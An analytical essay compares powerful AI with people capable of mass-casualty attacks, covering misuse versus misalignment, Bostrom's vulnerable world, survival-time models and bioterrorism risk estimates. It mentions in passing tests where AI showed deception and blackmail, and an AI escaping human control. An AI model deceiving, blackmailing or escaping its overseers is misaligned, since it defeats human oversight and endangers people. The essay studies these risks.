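# Comparing AI Risk with a Person Who Could Cause Mass Death: What the Analogy Shows and What It Does Not

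## The two cases and how an argument from analogy works

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare a powerful AI with a person who could cause mass death. The usual human example is someone able to release a pathogen that would start a pandemic. The AI is usually a future system that is better than any person at scientific and technical work. Some writers conclude that such a system would be dangerous, because a single skilled and malicious person already is. Others conclude that the alarm about AI looks overdone, because people able to do terrible harm have existed for decades and civilization has survived.

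Both camps reason by analogy. They take a conclusion about a familiar case, the dangerous person (the source case), and apply it to a less familiar one, the powerful AI (the target case). A disanalogy is a difference between the two cases that is relevant to the conclusion.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes the target case in detail in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The system he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away, or considerably further. He also explicitly compares AI with a dangerous person. Most people, he argues,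 grow up with values such as not harming others, but something goes wrong in some of them, and a fraction cause severe harm. He worries that an AI could turn into "a much more powerful version of such a person".

### Helper or actor

The phrase "AI could cause mass death" can refer to two different cases. In the first, which the field usually calls misuse, a person intends the harm and an AI makes that person more able to do it. In the second, called misalignment, the AI itself takes the harmful course, against the wishes of the people who run it.

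Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes the two cases by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who tells the system to do harm against the developer's intent, while in misalignment it is the AI, which does things it knows the developer did not intend. Amodei separates the cases with a thought experiment about a country of fifty million geniuses. To examine AI as an actor, he asks what the country itself wants. To examine AI as a helper, he supposes that the country follows orders, like a nation of mercenaries, and asks who might hire it.

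The dangerous person has a different role in each case. When the AI is a helper, he is part of the scenario rather than an analogue for the AI, and the AI adds to what he can do. This argument requires no assumptions about the AI's own aims. It depends on how many such people exist, how far short of their goal they fall, and how much of that gap an AI would close. When the AI is the actor, it takes the person's place, and the inference depends entirely on the resemblance between them.

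People move from one case to the other without noticing. The forum post *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* is an example. It first argues that a superintelligence could kill everyone by means no human can foresee, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton for the view that debating the method is pointless. It then adds, "in addition to this", a prediction by Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, that somebody will use AI to unleash a virus or bioweapon well before a superintelligence would. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence. The fact that some people would gladly release a virus is no reason to think that a superintelligence would want anyone dead, and a reader who accepts the second claim may come away thinking that it supports the first.

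Michael Nielsen (2025) makes the same move deliberately in *ASI existential risk*. He begins with a doomsday cultist who asks an artificial superintelligence (ASI) for help with a pathogen, and turns only later to an ASI that escapes human control. The cultist is modeled on Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Nielsen puts the two cases together because he thinks the basic danger is the power that ASI confers, whoever wields it, and that many people who find a rogue AI far-fetched have wrongly dismissed the whole risk on that ground. This seems right about capability, but it does little to establish motive. Easily available means of destruction are dangerous because someone would use them, and the cultist example leaves open whether an AI would.

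Treating the two cases as one also creates a practical problem. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that lowering one risk can raise the other. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it from outside, but a malicious person can also repurpose such a system. Likewise, an AI with less agency is less likely to pursue its own goals, but also less likely to resist someone who wants to misuse it. So someone who hears "AI is like a mass murderer" and calls for more obedient AI is addressing the risk that an AI will kill people itself, but doing so might raise the risk that an AI will help a person kill.

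### Easy nukes

The classic source case is an invented history from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It starts from a real event. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on that principle turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

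Bostrom then imagines what would happen next. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics, clever people start guessing the reason, some guess correctly, and scientists abroad find the trick independently. If governments try to confiscate glass, metal and batteries, there is too much of all three to collect. Nihilists, extortionists and people who only want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the optimistic ending, the survivors live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and the threat of execution on the spot. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put together a bomb any more. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

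The story illustrates a general hypothesis that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features.

- States cannot reliably watch and stop individuals or small groups, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes what they are about to do.
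- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act to a large degree out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These few are the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom's way out, far stronger preventive policing and global governance, is a separate and more contentious matter.

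"Devastation" here means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Such an event can leave survivors. Bostrom mentions a version of his hypothesis about extinction or permanent ruin, but he deliberately sets a lower threshold because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic measures. Citing easy nukes to support a claim about human extinction therefore adds a step that is not in the thought experiment.

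The argument depends on how many people have the means to cause mass destruction. One person with an easy bomb could not devastate civilization, because it would still be very hard to carry hundreds of bombs to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But Bostrom assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to cause such destruction, out of ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. If enough people had the means, hundreds of them would each destroy at least one city. A capable actor is a person, group or AI that has everything needed to cause a given catastrophe, whether or not it wants to. Disaster comes when the set of capable actors grows until it includes enough of the apocalyptic residual.

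How many people it takes to destroy civilization depends on how much harm each can do. Bostrom imagines a bomb that five semi-skilled people could build in a year, and thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. He then replaces the bomb with a biological agent that takes the same people and time to make but could kill billions after one release. One success would then be enough, and he expects civilization to fall within a few years. This second version is much closer to the comparison people make with AI.

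None of this shows that any such technology exists. Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, adding only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen approves of that restraint and proposes an opposing Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He also argues that chance explores only a tiny part of what is physically possible, whereas someone who understands a subject can search it deliberately, so ruin could be easy to cause even though it hasn't happened yet.

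In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early release of Bostrom's paper. He had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with any of guns, bombs, poison, germs or computers, though many people in technology claim this. He cites Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had looked for growth in the damage that small actors can do and found no strong trend. By Sandberg's estimate, a rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. A commenter fairly objected that thieves do not pay for the weapons they steal. Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policy built around extreme, unlikely scenarios tends to turn out badly.

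Hanson's criticism applies to people who claim that the world is already drifting towards easy nukes. It does not refute the thought experiment, which only describes what to expect if mass destruction became easy. Someone still has to show that AI would make it easy. When AI is the helper, that is more or less all that remains to be shown. When AI is the actor, the argument has a further gap, because the apocalyptic residual is a fact about billions of people with very mixed characters, and an AI is not a random draw from that population.

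### What an analogy has to supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes an argument from analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target, adds that the source has some further feature, and concludes that the target has that feature too, or a similar one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they too might carry life. The similarities do not make the conclusion certain, and the strength of the argument depends on how much they support it.

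The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set such arguments out as a table with one column for each case. Each row shows whether the cases match on a feature, and each column shows how the features of a single case are related, for instance whether one causes another. The encyclopedia pairs her table with three terms that it credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the set of features known to hold in both cases. The negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is everything known about the source that may or may not hold in the target. The feature that the argument is about, life in Reid's example, always starts in the neutral analogy because no one yet knows whether the target has it.

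An argument from analogy doesn't necessarily get stronger as the two cases match in more ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" between line segments, but nobody concludes that congruent line segments gather in groups because swans of the same colour often do.

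Hesse therefore set three conditions that go beyond counting similarities: the cases must share observable features, those features must be causally related to the one under dispute, and the target must not be known to lack something essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and by Hesse's standard that analogy failed when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. Her rules are somewhat too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that they also shared a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal. He knew of no causal link between that property and the other twelve, but it was still a good guess, and he called for an experiment to test it.

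The philosopher Paul Bartha keeps the idea behind Hesse's rules but makes the details less strict. He says a good analogical argument meets two conditions. First, the arguer must state how the shared features are connected, in the source case, to the feature they want to carry over to the target. Bartha calls this connection the prior association. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. It can't if the target lacks something the connection depends on. For example, of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps, of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. You judge that guess by checking whether everything used in the proof about rectangles has a counterpart in three dimensions, not by listing the ways boxes look like rectangles.

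The dangerous person and the AI are alike in many ways (both plan, use language and learn chemistry from books), but most of these similarities are irrelevant to the argument. Four parts of the comparison matter.

| Part | Dangerous person | Powerful AI | Kind of analogy | Link the arguer must state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | A small share of people want mass death, from hatred, revenge or delusion | Tests have turned up deception and blackmail; a lasting destructive aim is uncertain | Neutral | Why people come to want this, and what in an AI could do the same |
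| Capability | Rare expertise, plus hands and a body | More expertise than anyone, no body | Positive for knowledge, negative for hands | What stops most people, and whether an AI has it |
| Scale | One person or a small group, at human speed | Perhaps millions of copies of one model, much faster | Negative | Why the record of individuals should hold for copies |
| Control | Law, policing, colleagues, fear for one's own future | Training, testing, monitoring | Partly positive, partly neutral | Why a restraint works on people, and whether an AI gives it the same grip |

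Each part carries an argument, and each argument is short enough for one sentence.

1. Motive: some people go wrong, so an AI may.
2. Capability: one person could do it, so a more capable AI could.
3. Scale: no person has done it, so an AI will not.
4. Control: we restrict dangerous people, so we should restrict AI.

These arguments differ in how much they try to establish. The encyclopedia distinguishes between using an analogy to show that a claim deserves to be taken seriously and using it to show that the claim has a certain degree of probability. Claims that "an AI may" or "an AI could" do something are of the first, more modest kind, and one decent link between source and target might be enough to support them. "An AI will not" is a prediction. To support it by analogy, the record of human restraint must be informative about people and must also carry over to AI, which differs from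 people on nearly every row of the table. This is hard for an analogy to establish, and writers who use the analogy to reassure rarely acknowledge the difficulty. The argument from control has a different burden because its conclusion is about what people ought to do. It could fail even if AI were as dangerous as a murderer, for instance if the restrictions did not work.

Neither the argument from motive nor the argument from capability is enough on its own. An AI that wants to kill people but can't do anything is harmless, and so is an all-powerful AI that wants nothing bad and does what decent people ask. A case for AI risk that proves capability at length but only assumes motive is therefore incomplete.

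Critics who call the analogy false usually object to what it implies about motive. The sceptic Michael Shermer claimed that most AI doomsday prophecies rest on a "false analogy between human nature and computer nature". A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists said that he had it backwards, because writers on AI safety constantly warn against treating machines as human. If so, they can answer Shermer, but a writer who insists that an AI's mind is nothing like a person's cannot then cite human murderers as evidence of what the AI might want. Amodei acknowledges this difficulty when he says that his analogy of a country of geniuses is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

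### The pathogen is a different comparison

People also compare AI with the pathogen itself, and it is easy to confuse this with the comparison to the person who releases it. A virus has no aims or plans, so comparing AI to one naturally leads to questions about spread, containment and laboratory safety. Comparing AI to the person leads to questions about intent, skill and policing.

David Manheim, a researcher who has worked on both kinds of risk, argued against the virus version of the analogy in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), drawing three contrasts. First, pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences over ages, and receive a great deal of scientific attention. AI could attack bodies too, but also computers, courts, governments, infrastructure and the economy, few of which were designed to withstand it. Second, the world's defences against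 pandemics include well-funded health systems, decades of work on laboratory accidents and an international ban on biological weapons. Against AI risk, he counted at most a few thousand people and, on an optimistic guess, a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Third, biology has mandatory reporting and known safety standards, even if people often ignore them, while in AI nobody had settled what to report or to whom. This last contrast has since weakened a little. Amodei notes that California and New York have both passed laws requiring transparency from the largest AI developers.

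Replies on the forum LessWrong first challenged the details. One reader noted that pathogens can also infect crops and ecosystems, and Manheim answered that much the same logic applies to other hosts as to humans. A second reader doubted that any immunologist would call the field well understood, since the answer to most practical questions is "it depends", often on things nobody knows. Manheim granted the uncertainty but argued that biology has gold-standard ways to find answers, such as trials, whereas nobody can verify that an AI system is safe without deploying it, and even deployment is a weak check.

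The better objection came from a commenter who gives his name as Steve. He did not dispute the list of differences, but he objected to adding up likenesses, subtracting differences and declaring the analogy good or bad overall. He said that asking whether Steve and David are more alike or more different means nothing without a topic. They are nearly identical in a conversation about cardiovascular physiology, but probably not in one about films. A difference can only invalidate, or fail to invalidate, a particular point that someone is trying to make.

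Manheim did not really dispute the logic. He argued that people make the comparison badly in practice, so a general warning is justified. He offered to soften the title to say that biorisk is "often" unhelpful, or misleading as a general analogy, and Steve thought either would be an improvement. Manheim also gave examples of comparisons he accepts. One is that AI progress is exponential, and the world learned from Covid-19 to intervene early against exponential growth. Another is that countries may pursue AI as they pursued biological weapons, because it looks powerful, without appreciating what happens if it escapes control. He rejects the bare claim that AI poses uncontrollable risks "like pathogens do", or that governments should regulate it the way they regulate pathogens.

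Steve has the stronger argument, and I think most readers of the exchange would agree. His test, which is close to Bartha's, is to identify the point of the analogy and then ask whether a difference affects that point. Applying it to Manheim's list gives a mixed result when the source case is a person instead of a pathogen. The contrast in targets mostly disappears, because a malicious person can also attack computers, power grids and governments. The contrast in safeguards remains, because states have centuries of practice at restraining people and almost none at restraining an AI.

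## How likely it is that someone able to cause mass death will do so

Bostrom's story of easy nukes ends in ruin because so many people have the means of destruction that some of them are sure to use it. Bostrom did not work out how many people that takes, or how long, but the physician John Sotos did in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), using a model with only two inputs. Sotos was partly interested in why nobody has detected a civilization elsewhere, which might be explained if civilizations tend to end soon after they learn to engineer microbes. But the model works for any weapon, and its two inputs determine how likely it is that someone able to cause mass death will do so.

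### From one person's chance to everyone's

If E actors are capable of causing the catastrophe and each has a chance P of doing so in a given year, the chance that a particular actor does not is 1 − P. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them does so that year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilization survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the y at which that chance falls to one half. Setting (1 − P)^(Ey) = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives y = ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, ln(1 − P) is approximately −P, and ln 0.5 is about −0.7, so the median is about 0.7/(EP). Because this depends only on the product of E and P, having ten times as many people with the means shortens the median about as much as making each person ten times as likely to use them.

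Sotos put today's E at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia because of their nuclear arsenals. To guess how far biotechnology might raise it, he searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. This count is generous, because some authors publish under more than one name and, as Sotos concedes, far fewer people engineer organisms. It is best read as the number of people who might be able to exploit a dangerous discovery made by someone else. Putting that count into his formula gives the following results.

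| Yearly chance per person (P) | Median time to catastrophe | Time until the total risk reaches 1 per cent | Chance of 20 years with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3.9 years | 20 days | 3% |
| 1 in 10 million | 39 years | 7 months | 70% |
| 1 in 100 million | 390 years | 6 years | 96% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,900 years | 56 years | 99.6% |

The rows differ only in P, which nobody has measured. The median makes the bottom row look safer than it is. A median of 3,900 years implies a 1 per cent chance of civilization ending within 56 years, a risk few people would accept from a technology.

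Sotos makes several assumptions, and he is open about them.

- The actors are independent. If one attack inspires another, or if many actors share a reason to act at the same moment, the formula no longer holds.
- E and P stay constant. If E instead grew by 2 per cent a year, the median of 3,900 years would shrink to about 220.
- The weapon never fails, and its first use ends civilization. Sotos leaves out near misses and whatever people would learn from them.
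- Everyone has the same P. He points out how badly this can go wrong: if a single person acquires the skill in order to use it, that person's P is 1 and the expected survival time is zero.

The third assumption makes the model overstate the danger, probably by a lot, since most people who attempt something difficult and unfamiliar fail. The second probably makes the model understate it. Sotos defines E as the number of people who could both make the weapon and deliver it despite society's defences, so better defences lower E. P covers every reason the weapon might go off, including folly and ineptitude as well as hatred, so only part of P is about people who want mass death. Sotos would also count in E any machine intelligence that had such a weapon, but human psychology can't be used to estimate P for a machine, and copies of one AI model would hardly be independent of each other.

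Sotos generalized a model that J. Cooper published in 2013, which gave a much longer survival time. Cooper started with ten billion people, let the population grow by 2 per cent a year, and gave each person a one in ten million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills, on average, half of everyone alive. Sotos reports that the mean time to extinction, defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, was 8,000 years.

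The 8,000 years is the time to extinction, and most of it passes after nearly everyone has died. It is not the expected time to a catastrophe. With ten billion people and a one-in-ten-million chance each per year, there would be about a thousand releases in the first year. In Sotos's formula, the same inputs give a median time to the first release of about six hours. Cooper's population must last as long as it does largely because each attack kills half of it instead of everyone, and because the dead include people who would have attacked later. Once only a few hundred thousand people remain, releases come decades apart, and the survivors have time to double their numbers in between.

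### How little a clean record proves

Nobody has yet killed millions of people with an engineered pathogen, but this fact, which people who doubt the danger cite, is only weak evidence that such an event is unlikely. If such events arrive at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is e^(−20r), which falls below 5 per cent only when r is above about 0.15. So 20 years without an event rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about 15 per cent a year.

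As a rule of thumb, the highest annual rate compatible with a record of no events is 3 divided by the number of years in the record. Excluding a rate of 1 per cent a year would therefore require 300 years without an event. Counting from 1945 excludes only rates above about 4 per cent, and even that overstates the evidence, because years in which almost nobody had the ability don't show what people do when they have it.

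The record rules out some combinations, as the last column of the table shows. If 180,000 people could end civilization and each had a one in a million chance of doing so every year, the odds of going 20 years without a catastrophe would be about 3 per cent. Either far fewer people are capable or each of them is less dangerous. But we cannot use the record to tell whether the yearly chance per person is one in ten million or one in a billion. Twenty years without a catastrophe is the most likely outcome at both rates, although the median time to catastrophe is 39 years at the higher rate and 3,900 years at the lower.

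### When the willing become able

Amodei argues that the motive for mass killing and the ability to carry it out may be negatively correlated. Giving everyone the same P ignores this correlation, which may have kept the world safe so far. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined character. Such a person rarely wants to sacrifice his future to kill millions of strangers. A disturbed loner may want to kill that many people, and may be able to carry out a school shooting, but he lacks the ability to release a plague.

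Amodei worries that AI help breaks this link. If anyone can use a genius-level AI that patiently guides them through every step and fixes their mistakes, the loner gains the specialist's ability while keeping his own motives.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 10,000 specialists could start a devastating epidemic, and that each has a one in ten million chance per year of doing so. Suppose also that 100,000 people would like to kill as many others as possible. Each of them would have a one in 100,000 chance per year of starting such an epidemic if they knew how, but none of them does. The specialists contribute a risk of 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.1 per cent a year, and the would-be killers contribute none. At that rate, the median wait for a catastrophe is about 700 years.

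If an AI gives the ability to one in a hundred of the would-be killers, those 1,000 people add 1,000 ÷ 100,000, or 1 percentage point, to the annual risk. The total rises from 0.1 to 1.1 per cent, and the median wait drops to about 63 years. The risk has grown elevenfold, although the number of capable people has grown by only a tenth. An analyst who assumed that the newcomers resembled the specialists would have missed almost all of the increase. If the AI gave the ability to all 100,000, the world could expect about one such attack a year.

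The example is only as reliable as its most speculative number, the one in 100,000. If the would-be killers were no more likely than the specialists to choose this method, the thousand newcomers would add a negligible 0.01 per cent a year. So the argument holds only if there are violent people who would take up this kind of violence once they could.

Amodei says the best objection to his view, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people may never use a model to cause mass death even if it could in principle help them do so. An epidemic may well infect the person who starts it, is hard to aim, and does not fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Starting one also takes months of patient work, and most disturbed people may not have that patience even with an AI to guide them.

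The objection is more common than Amodei suggests. Al Mauroni, who writes on weapons policy, asks in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* why an angry loner wouldn't simply buy a rifle at a gun show and shoot up a mall. He also doubts that such a person would work alone for so long without telling anyone.

Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection. The motives of disturbed people can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists will spend years on a plan, as the hijackers of September 11, 2001 did. Even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". He would still bet against an attack happening right after one becomes widely possible, but his claim is about millions of people over several years.

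The reply is partly convincing. The hijackers show that a person can be patient and also want to commit mass murder. But they belonged to an organization, and organizations have been wary of contagious weapons. According to *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), al-Qaeda and ISIS steered their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person, possibly because an epidemic would also kill people on their own side. The point that a motive only has to arise once would settle the matter if every attempt succeeded, as in Sotos's model, but a single attempt by a real person would most likely fail.

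### People who had both

Amodei names three cases that combined skill with the will to kill, and says such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult on which Nielsen based his imagined doomsday cultist, had the most resources. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that it attracted several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. Its subway attack killed 14 people and injured hundreds more, and Ord counts 22 deaths across all its attacks. The cult also tried and failed to make a biological weapon.

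Ord calls Aum perhaps the best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, says that this is false and that the research record makes it clear enough that Ord should not be repeating it. If Thorstad is right, the case people cite most often as proof that somebody wants everyone dead does not belong in the apocalyptic residual. Aum would still show that skilled people can join a murderous project, which is all that Amodei's argument needs.

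The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the US Army's biodefence programme whose expertise and laboratory almost no one else could match. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Amodei therefore writes only that Ivins "seems to have" been responsible. Investigators suggested that he wanted to revive support for a vaccine programme he had worked on. If so, he was an able specialist who killed people without wanting to cause mass death.

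Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who came to hate technological society, worked alone and with little money. His bombs killed three people and injured 23 over nearly 20 years, during which the FBI could not find him. His talent helped him avoid capture, but being talented at mathematics does not make someone good at killing large numbers of people.

These cases support Amodei's claim that able and willing people exist but are rare. They are weaker evidence that such people would have killed millions if they could. Amodei notes that none of the attackers used a contagious agent, and thinks this was because even they couldn't obtain one. Some of the experts Righetti cites think that Aum and Kaczynski might have tried a virus if they'd had access to modern biology. Perhaps Aum would have, since it did try biological weapons. For Kaczynski this is guesswork, and the fact that he chose individual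 victims counts against it.

### People who say they want everyone dead

Few scholars have directly studied who would kill everyone if they could. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Émile Torres (2016) complained that researchers who study existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, had said surprisingly little about this question. Torres calls dangers that come from someone's choices or mistakes "agential risks", and in 2018 published two papers that tried to catalogue the kinds of people and groups who might destroy the world on purpose or by accident. Torres (2023) later reassessed that framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* ("omnicidal" means wanting to kill everyone).

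This work shows that some people want to cause mass death. Righetti cites Torres for online communities whose members openly discuss using pathogens and accept that bystanders would die. He also lists outlooks that could give someone a reason to kill on that scale, such as doomsday belief, radical environmentalism and anti-natalism. Anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, is mostly a peaceful position, so the number of people who hold it is weak evidence of how many would turn to violence.

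Survey answers are also weak evidence of what people will do. In studies of what political scientists call the need for chaos, a sizeable minority of Americans agree that society should be burned to the ground, but hardly any of them have acted on it. The yearly homicide rate in the United States is 5 to 8 per 100,000 people, and most of those killings have nothing to do with hating humanity. Agreeing with a statement takes almost no effort, whereas an attack would take months of work and probably end the attacker's life. Surveys can also miss people who are dangerous, because someone with a real plan has every reason to hide it from a pollster.

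Surveys and forums can show that the idea of mass destruction appeals to more than a handful of people, which makes it hard to argue that P is zero, but they can't show what P is. Righetti tried to estimate it by multiplying the number of people who hold such beliefs by the share of people who act violently on extreme beliefs of other kinds. He got a range of 0.00002 to 0.01 attempts per million people per year. The top of that range is 500 times the bottom, and he treats the whole range as a lower bound because he had looked at only three ideologies.

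### Two attempts at a number

Righetti's report, published by the research organization GovAI, is the most explicit attempt to combine these factors. It covers one scenario, in which a person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies the number of people who could do it, the share of them who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

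He estimates that about 89,000 people in the world could do it now (range 23,000 to 405,000). He assumes that each year 0.3 per million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try, meaning they would put in at least a month of effort. His rate is 0.03 per million for science and engineering graduates and 0.01 per million for everyone else. This gives about a 1 per cent chance of an attack each year. He estimates that each attack has a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill 2.5 million people on average. After simulating the uncertainty in each input, he gets a 0.15 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic and about 2,000 expected deaths a year.

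He then supposes that AI gives the laboratory skill to an extra 10 per cent of science graduates and also helps attackers plan. About 981,000 people would then be able to do it. If nobody puts new safeguards in place, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.0 per cent and the expected deaths to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower figures, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The ranges are very wide, and Righetti's range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to 13 per cent.

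Righetti estimates that specialists are ten times as likely to try to cause mass death as science graduates, and 30 times as likely as everyone else. This conflicts with Amodei's argument, in which specialists are the least dangerous group per head. Righetti reasons, sensibly, that specialists know the option exists and that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. The suspicion against Ivins is consistent with this. The forecasters Righetti drew on also judged specialists to be orders of magnitude more likely to try than other people.

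The two views are easier to reconcile than they look, because Amodei is talking about who wants to cause mass death and Righetti about who tries to. A loner who wants to but can't will seldom spend a month trying. He may start if he gains the ability, and Righetti allows for this by doubling the rate of trying for non-specialists in the AI scenario. Even so, the newly capable people in his model are less dangerous per head than the specialists, so the risk grows about sevenfold while the number of capable people grows elevenfold. In the invented example above, by contrast, a 10% increase in capable people multiplied the risk by eleven. Amodei's conclusion that AI raises the risk a great deal therefore holds without his premise about motive, because if enough ordinary people gain the ability, the risk can rise that much even when only a tiny fraction of them try.

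The rate of trying is also the least certain input. Righetti expects it to be harder to estimate than the others, although governments with secret files might do better. He counted about two cases in 30 years of terrorists who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, or 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with publicly known attempts by Americans to kill their president gave 0.1. Some survey respondents gave figures as high as 100 per million for specialists, but he suspected they had misread the question.

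Public data may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known incidents involving the poison ricin this century, roughly one every three years. Some experts told Righetti they felt strongly that the real number of people with such intentions was above ten a year. If they are right, the "clean record" partly reflects which cases the police chose to announce. The rate also changes over time, although Sotos assumed it was constant. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. Covid-19 does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to ISIS or al-Qaeda, though one might have expected it to.

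The other estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), which surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. More than three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59 per cent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In Sotos's terms, the median wait would fall from about 230 years to about 46.

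Most respondents thought AI would not pass that test until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran it and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already passed by April 2025. Taken literally, the respondents' answers then implied the higher figure, but the experts might not have stood by it, because someone who learns that AI has passed a test early may decide that the test was less demanding than it looked. Still, they clearly underestimated how fast AI was improving, and their baseline of 0.3 per cent depended partly on that underestimate.

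The same experts thought precautions would undo most of the increase. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also kept their best models closed and hard to trick, and firms selling synthetic DNA had to screen orders and customers.

The two estimates measure different things, so their apparent agreement does not confirm either one. Righetti counts only lone actors and uses a threshold of 10,000 deaths, while the institute's figure covers every human cause, including states and accidents, and uses a threshold of 100,000. The estimates are also not independent, because Righetti co-wrote the paper behind the survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used its results as one of his inputs. It is also hard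 to check the estimates against history, because at a risk of 1.5 per cent a year there would still be about a 74 per cent chance of 20 years without an event.

### Whether the numbers are inflated

Thorstad thinks that leading estimates of this kind of risk are too high. He criticizes Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Like Sotos, Ord reasons that as more people become able to use a technique, the chance grows that one of them means harm. Ord then asks what happens once those people include a group like Aum. Thorstad replies that asking this question does not amount to an argument. Even if some group has the motive, he says, Ord still has to show that biotechnology will soon give it the means to end civilization for good, and Thorstad finds no serious attempt to do so in Ord's book.

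He has some evidence of his own. In a study of synthetic biology, Catherine Jefferson and colleagues call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect any real attack to be crude, with far fewer victims than in the scenarios. A thousand-page report on risky virus research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled at most 80 million deaths and never mentioned existential risk. One reader objected that this evidence is about the present, and that nobody in 2023 could have empirical support for the dangers of home biology in 2085.

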